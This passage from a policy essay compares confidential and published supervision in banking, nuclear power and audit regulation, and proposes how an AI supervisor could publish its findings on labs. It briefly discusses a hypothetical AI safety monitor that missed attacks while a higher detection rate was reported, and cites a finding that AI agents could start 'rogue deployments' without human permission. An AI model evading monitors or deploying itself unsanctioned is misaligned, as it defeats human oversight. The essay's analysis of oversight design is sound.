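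Publishing a bad result seems to work best when the regulator also announces what will happen next. Goldstein and Sapra attribute much of the success of the 2009 tests to the Federal Reserve telling banks in advance what they needed to pass and what they would have to do if they fell short. European regulators' first tests, in 2010, did little for the regulators' reputation because many people didn't believe the results. An AI supervisor that published Larkfield's 74 percent should publish the restriction on the model at the same time.

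Some economic theory also supports keeping results deliberately vague. In a model by Goldstein and Leitner, which Goldstein and Sapra summarize, a bank suffers an extra loss if its assets end up worth less than 1. Banks that don't yet know their own values can insure each other by agreeing that each will receive the average value. In good times the average is above 1, so they all avoid the loss. Publishing individual results would then only exclude the weak banks from the agreement.

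In bad times, some disclosure helps. Suppose four banks have assets worth 1.3, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and each needs at least 1 to avoid a loss. If all four share risk, they average 0.9 and none avoids the loss. If the regulator publishes every value, only the first bank avoids it. But if the regulator reveals only that the first three banks are in one group and the fourth is in another, the first three can share risk with each other. They average exactly 1, so all three avoid the loss.

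AI labs have no such reason to want vague grades. Giving a careless lab the same grade as two careful ones doesn't make the careless lab's models safer, and it takes away the careful labs' reward. Of the drawbacks Goldstein and Sapra describe, the temptation to work on passing the test matters most for labs.

### How quickly a grade goes out of date

The value of publishing a grade also depends on whether it contains anything that outsiders don't already know. In *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000) found that supervisors and bond rating agencies each had information that would have helped the other predict changes at large banking companies. Overall, supervisors' confidential assessments predicted future performance less accurately than stock or bond market indicators, except when the assessments were based on a recent inspection.

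Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, estimated how recent an examiner's rating has to be to identify failing banks better than public data does. They took the latest ratings of 9,880 banks at the end of 1987 and checked how well these identified the 244 that failed in the two years from April 1988. For comparison, they built a simple statistical model from seven figures in the banks' public reports, such as capital, income and overdue loans. The ratings did better than the model only if they were no more than two quarters old.

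Examiners are still needed because published figures are useful only if they're accurate, and examinations help keep them accurate. Ratings are also supposed to describe a bank's condition, not to predict failure.

A lab's grade would probably go out of date much faster than a bank's. METR's verdict on Anthropic's July models was almost four months old by the time the public could read it. Outsiders also have no equivalent of the seven figures to use between reports, because benchmark scores mostly measure what a model can do, not how well the lab controls it. A recent examination is therefore more valuable for a lab than for a bank, and an old grade is more misleading.

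People may overlook even good public information. Liberty Street Economics (2025), the New York Fed's research blog, reports that public data showed banks' vulnerabilities as early as the first quarter of 2022. Stock investors began paying attention only after the run in March 2023, and then to fewer than a third of listed banks. They seem to have followed media coverage more than the banks' condition.

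That somewhat weakens the argument in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024) that earlier disclosure might have let outsiders raise the alarm about SVB. More data alone might not have been enough, but a plain public statement that SVB's board and risk managers weren't doing their jobs would have been harder to overlook than a figure in a quarterly report.

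### Can secret oversight earn trust?

The public is worried about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent of US adults think AI is developing too fast and 8 percent think it is developing too slowly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Neither question covered what kind of oversight would reassure people.

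There doesn't seem to be a study showing that secret oversight can earn the public's trust. Americans keep their savings in banks whose examination ratings they can't see, but deposit insurance is enough to explain that. Most depositors don't need to trust the examiners, because the government will repay them if their bank fails. No insurance fund could do the same for the victims of an AI catastrophe.

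The closest evidence is a survey of about 6,000 American households after SVB's collapse. Information from the Federal Reserve and the FDIC made people less likely to withdraw their money, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Researchers find regulator communication may ease bank runs* (2023). The same information from politicians was likely to sway only their own voters. People will evidently believe a regulator without seeing its files. But both agencies had existed for decades, and the survey tested what they said in public, not what they kept secret. People might trust a new AI agency no more than they trusted the politicians if the president could dismiss its leaders.

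Goldstein and Sapra argue that a commitment to publish builds trust, because people no longer have to wonder whether regulators are hiding bad news. When the Federal Reserve planned to withhold individual banks' results from its pandemic stress tests, Schoenholtz and Cecchetti (2020) predicted in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that this would damage the credibility of the whole program. These are a theoretical argument and an opinion piece, so the evidence that publication builds trust is thin too. A harsh report would presumably, and rightly, lower trust in the lab it described.

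The practical uses of public reports are easier to defend. *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) points out that outsiders can't easily tell whether bank examinations are timely or thorough. If an AI supervisor published its main findings with dates, a legislator could ask why a problem had gone unfixed for two years, and a hospital could ask Larkfield whether the weak monitor also protected the product it was buying. Prescott and Slivinski recognize that supervisors can be unaccountable and suggest auditing the supervisor after a bank fails. With AI, that audit would come too late if the first failure were the one the supervisor existed to prevent.

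Researchers need public records as well. Kleymenova and Tomy could compare secret orders with public ones only because the termination notices happened to reveal some of the secret ones. If an AI agency published nothing, outside economists could not find out whether its examinations made labs safer, and Congress would have to rely on the agency's own account.

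## Designs that keep evidence confidential and publish conclusions

Some regulators already publish their conclusions about a company while keeping much of the evidence confidential. American nuclear inspectors, the regulator of American audit firms and British financial regulators differ in what they publish and what they withhold. Private evaluators have begun to do something similar at AI labs.

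### Nuclear inspectors who publish

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) usually stations at least two inspectors at a plant. They walk the site, read the operator's own records of faults and sit in on meetings. The NRC normally posts a report on their work within about 45 days of the end of each quarter. For each significant finding, the NRC explains which requirement the plant broke and what the operator did about it. It also gives the finding a color, from green (very low safety significance) through white and yellow to red. Anything worse than green brings extra inspections, which outsiders can also follow.

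For security inspections, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes only a cover letter. Readers can learn from it whether inspectors found anything worse than green, the lowest level of significance, but not which fence or camera was deficient. An AI supervisor could publish similarly limited findings about a lab's defenses against theft.

Inspectors can miss problems, or fail to act on them, even when their reports are published. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid over a period of years, while resident inspectors worked on the site. When workers found the hole in March 2002, only a steel liner less than half an inch thick was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001 but let it run until mid-February 2002. The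 agency's inspector general later concluded that they made that decision largely to spare the owner money.

The nuclear industry also has private inspections. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants but keeps the grades from the public. Unplanned shutdowns are now much rarer than in the 1980s, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the public inspections and how much from the private ones. The two have coexisted for decades, so publishing a government inspector's reports evidently doesn't end all confidential criticism.

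### Twelve months to fix a problem

The PCAOB, which inspects the firms that audit listed American companies, splits each inspection report in two. The public part describes audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion, without naming the client. The other part criticizes the firm's quality controls, such as how its partners supervise their staff. If the firm fixes those problems to the board's satisfaction within twelve months, the criticisms stay confidential.

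PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) explains how staff judge whether a firm has fixed the problems it was criticized for. The largest firms, which the PCAOB inspects every year, should send a written plan within 60 days. At the end of the year allowed for fixes, staff ask whether the firm has made a real change, whether the change addresses the criticism, and whether it is well designed, in use and working. A firm that couldn't finish in a year may still pass if it has made reasonable progress. If the same criticism keeps recurring, staff expect more than another training course. A firm that fails has 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to overrule the board.

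In 2024 the board ruled on 101 reports and found that firms had left at least one criticism unfixed in about 34 percent of them, according to PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). The board still publishes unfixed criticisms, and on September 1, 2026, it released some from two earlier reports (PCAOB, 2026).

But publication can come long after the twelve months. In October 2011 the board released criticisms of Deloitte from a report it had issued in May 2008. By then, clients who wanted to act on the criticisms were reading about audits at least four years old. After a similar delay, published criticisms of an AI lab would describe weaknesses in models the lab had long since replaced.

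### Do audit firms and their clients respond?

Research on the twelve-month rule suggests that firms improve, but it is harder to show that fear of publication is the reason. *No news is bad news* (Johnson, Reichelt and Soileau, 2018) studied the annually inspected firms from 2007 to 2015. After the twelve months passed, these firms' fees fell and measures of their clients' financial reporting improved. Fees rose again three years after the board published the criticisms, so any damage to a firm's reputation seems to have been temporary.

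The criticisms also seem to concern things that affect audit quality. Aobdia (2020), in *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firms’ Quality Control System Deficiencies*, found that firms with more quality-control problems did worse audits, and that failing to fix the problems hurt quality further.

An audit firm also has reason to fix a problem because inspectors will return and may look harder next time. Liu and Matsuno (2026), in *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*, point out that earlier studies can't separate an auditor's fear of this year's findings from its fear of closer scrutiny later. They have proposed a model that could, but have no results yet. If auditors are motivated mainly by fear of closer scrutiny later, an AI supervisor could get much of the benefit while publishing very little.

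Clients don't seem to learn much from the published criticisms. In *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information to the market?* (2018), Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich found no sign that clients reacted when the PCAOB released them. Some firms had lost market share before the release, and Buslepp and colleagues think clients already expected the criticisms. A hospital buying AI from Larkfield might be less well informed.

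The public part of the PCAOB's reports wasn't much use to clients either, at least in the early years. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, examined 545 reports and found that the number of weaknesses in them didn't predict which firms gained or lost market share. Clients had responded to the older system, in which audit firms reviewed one another. Those reviews were less independent, because a firm chose its own reviewer and was more likely to switch after a bad result. In December 2001 Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review shortly before Andersen admitted shredding documents about Enron. Although the PCAOB had better inspectors, clients learned more from the older reports. Those included quality-control problems and an overall verdict, and Lennox and Pittman traced the clients' response to those two things.

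An AI supervisor that publishes only a list of defects could make the same mistake. Readers need an overall verdict on the lab's controls and a statement of how deeply the examiners looked, which the proposed AI Assurance Levels would provide.

### What happens before publication

The confidential stage before a report is published can also hide changes to its conclusions. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26 percent of the audits they checked at the four largest firms in 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. At Ernst & Young, the rate fell from 37 percent to 5 percent over the same period. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), the 2025 rate would have been 14 to 17 percent if the earlier trend had continued.

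The firms may have improved. But the SEC had also replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and the author suspects that the regulator became more lenient. A firm can challenge findings in a draft report, and the law keeps the exchange secret, so outsiders can't tell whether inspectors found fewer problems or the board removed some. The author admits that the suspicion is speculative. That is also a fair criticism of the system, because an honest board has no good way to disprove such a suspicion.

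Leaks of confidential information can also help the firm being inspected. Staff who had moved from the PCAOB to KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to check. McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues found in *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss* that clients left KPMG at a higher rate after the leak became public. An equivalent leak would give an AI lab the examiners' unused test questions.

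PCAOB staff suggested changes, which are not board policy, in slides prepared for discussion in summer 2026. Under these changes, the PCAOB would keep the twelve-month rule and rate the severity of each finding, which would help readers. It would also stop publishing some lesser findings.

### Experts whom the regulator approves and the firm pays

British financial regulators can order a bank or insurer to undergo a review by a "skilled person", usually an accounting, law or consulting firm. The regulator sets the questions and either approves the reviewer or appoints one itself. The bank pays in both cases, which is a weakness, but it can't pick a lenient reviewer without the regulator's consent, and it has a legal duty to cooperate. Regulators order a few dozen reviews in most years and publish the totals, but they normally keep the reports confidential.

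This would suit an AI supervisor that couldn't hire enough experts of its own. The supervisor could order Larkfield to admit a specialist team for three weeks and still decide for itself what to do with the findings.

This approach can be slow. In January 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ordered a review of how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. It received the final report in September 2016 and published a summary in autumn 2017. Many of the businesses didn't trust a summary. Parliament's Treasury Committee asked a barrister to compare it with the full report. The people who had lost money could read the full findings only because the committee published the report itself in February 2018, four years after the FCA ordered the review.

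Nobody seems to have tested whether these reviews make firms safer. The barrister's role is the most useful part of this example for AI, because someone who has read the whole file can tell the public whether a summary is fair without revealing the file's contents.

### Redaction notices

When a company removes information from a report, a private evaluator can use a redaction notice to tell readers that information was removed and whether the evaluator's conclusions depend on it. In October 2026, METR set out an approach to working with AI companies that allows it to disclose both.

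METR had already tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make them very hard to stop. METR states in the report's notice that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report says otherwise.

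The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier deals. But METR was candid about how much the notice left out:

- A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information.
- METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed some interesting supporting details that the notice didn't cover.
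- To protect its relationships with the companies, METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it also left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question.

Silent withdrawal is the most serious of these problems. Suppose five labs join an assessment and the two with the worst results leave before publication. The report could be accurate about the other three and still make the industry look better than it is. METR could prevent this by naming the participants on the first day, although some labs might then refuse to join.

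A notice is most informative when it reports a problem with the evidence. Readers of METR's November study of research speed at Anthropic learned that most of the best evidence was missing, so they could discount the conclusion, but they couldn't check it. Few people inside METR can check such work either, because METR restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename (METR, *How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

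### Full records for the supervisor, summaries for the public

*Who Can Say No?* would routinely separate confidential evidence from published conclusions for every consequential decision at a lab. The public summary that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would cover who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it beforehand and what happened afterward. It would name any manager who overrode a warning. The supervisor would keep the names of the people who objected confidential, so that a junior engineer could object without being punished for it.

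Anything missing from the summary needs a stated reason and period. The lab can keep a record's contents secret but must disclose that the record exists. This rule is stricter than METR's notice, which covers only what METR considers important.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want each lab to publish how long it took to build a new system and how long an independent team took to finish a predefined review. If Larkfield built a model in five months and the review took seven, it could be training the next model before anyone had resolved the problems in the first. They call this backlog "review debt". The two numbers don't measure safety, because the time a review takes doesn't show how good it was.

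The proposal's main attraction is that a lab could start publishing summaries and review times next week without a contract or a law. Nobody has tried it. Three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions. They admit that naming people may push managers toward whatever choice is easiest to defend, much as a surgeon can lower his death rate by refusing the sickest patients.

### One finding on a 90-day schedule

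Larkfield's monitor, which caught 74 percent of new attacks rather than the reported 96, is an example of how these parts could work together. Twelve months would be far too long to wait, because the monitored model could help train a successor in that time. The dates below are illustrative.

| Day | What happens in private | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Examiners have the logs, all 200 attacks and the results. They order that a human approve every change the model makes to training code | Nothing yet |
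| 3 | The agency sends Larkfield's board the finding | The lab's name, the topic, the severity, the restriction and the repair deadline. Larkfield withdraws the 96 percent figure |
| 14 | The board answers: does it accept the finding, who approved internal use, and who will fix the monitor? The agency shows its evidence for extending the restriction | Whether the board answered on time and accepted the finding |
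| 60 | Larkfield submits its repair, and examiners begin new tests | Nothing new |
| 90 | An outside reviewer compares the agency's public report with the full file | If Larkfield has fixed the monitor, the old and new detection rates. If not, the full finding, the board's answer and the agency's next order |
| 365 | The reviewer checks whether each secret item still needs to be secret | A list of what remains secret, with reasons and new expiry dates |

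The first notice leaves out the 74 percent because the monitor is still weak on day 3, and publishing the number would reveal this to an attacker. By day 90, either Larkfield has repaired the monitor or the agency can take the model off training code altogether. If the monitor also protects a public product, the reviewer could allow a further delay for a stated period.

Some information would stay secret much longer: descriptions of the 52 attacks that the monitor missed, the unused test questions, Larkfield's training methods and the names of staff who spoke to examiners. Larkfield could ask the agency to withhold other information, but the outside reviewer would make the final decision. Neither Larkfield nor the agency could appoint or dismiss that reviewer. Congress might give the job to its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

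Unlike the PCAOB, the agency would publish a problem even after the lab had fixed it. Otherwise hospitals might never learn why Larkfield had withdrawn its figure.

### Would labs stop being frank?

Defenders of bank-style secrecy would object that no sensible lab will report its own flaws if the agency may publish them 90 days later. The schedule therefore needs more lenient rules for flaws that a lab reports itself. The agency would not name the lab on day 3, and if the lab met the deadline, the flaw would appear only in industry totals. A lab would not get this protection if examiners found the flaw first, even if the lab hadn't known about it, so labs would have a reason to look for their own flaws.

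This usually keeps admitting a flaw cheaper than hiding it. In the candor example, which uses invented figures, Larkfield pays $4 million to admit a flaw and an expected $11.7 million to hide one that the examiners would publish if they found it. Missing the repair deadline would now add $15 million in lost business. If Larkfield has a 20 percent chance of missing it, admitting the flaw costs an expected $7 million (4 + 0.2 × 15), still much less than hiding it. Hiding becomes cheaper if the chance of missing the deadline is above about 51 percent.

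So the schedule would discourage labs from reporting flaws that nobody knows how to fix, and at an AI lab those may be the most dangerous ones. The agency could address this by adopting the PCAOB's allowance for reasonable progress. If a repair can't be finished in 60 days, the agency could agree to milestones, keep the model restricted in the meantime, and publish only if the lab missed one. Officials could abuse that discretion to keep an embarrassing problem quiet for years, so the outside reviewer should have to approve each extension.

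A lab that has already published a false figure must correct it in any case, even though doing so will cause some embarrassment. Otherwise, customers will go on relying on a number that both the lab and the government know is wrong.

Audit firms at least keep talking to their regulator under a similar threat. In the cases the PCAOB decided in 2024, firms sent its staff an average of two draft responses for comment before the deadline. But these discussions were about problems that inspectors had already found, so they are weak evidence that firms will volunteer problems inspectors haven't found.

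### Could anyone check the summaries?

Supporters of public audits would object that people have to trust the agency to accept its summaries, and the unexplained fall in the PCAOB's deficiency rate shows why they might not. The main answer is the outside reviewer, who would read the whole file for every serious finding like Larkfield's. A random sample might be enough for lesser findings. If the agency published 40 summaries a year, four of them misleading, and the reviewer checked eight at random, the reviewer would have a 61 percent chance of picking at least one of the misleading ones.

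The agency should also publish how many draft findings its senior officials dropped or softened, and the reviewer should see the drafts. If a lab's reported deficiencies fell by more than half in a year, outsiders could tell whether the examiners had found fewer problems or senior officials had removed some.

When examiners finish their work, the agency could publish a digital fingerprint of the record, a short string of characters computed from its contents. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the string, but anyone who later gets the record can use the string to check whether someone has altered it. This would make it harder to rewrite the record unnoticed, but it would not reveal whether examiners had failed to collect evidence.

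Readers would still have to trust the reviewer until the secrecy expired. Sometimes the public evidence will be too thin to support the conclusion, as it was in much of METR's study of Anthropic. The reviewer should then say so on the first page of the summary, and the full file should go to the congressional committees that oversee the agency.
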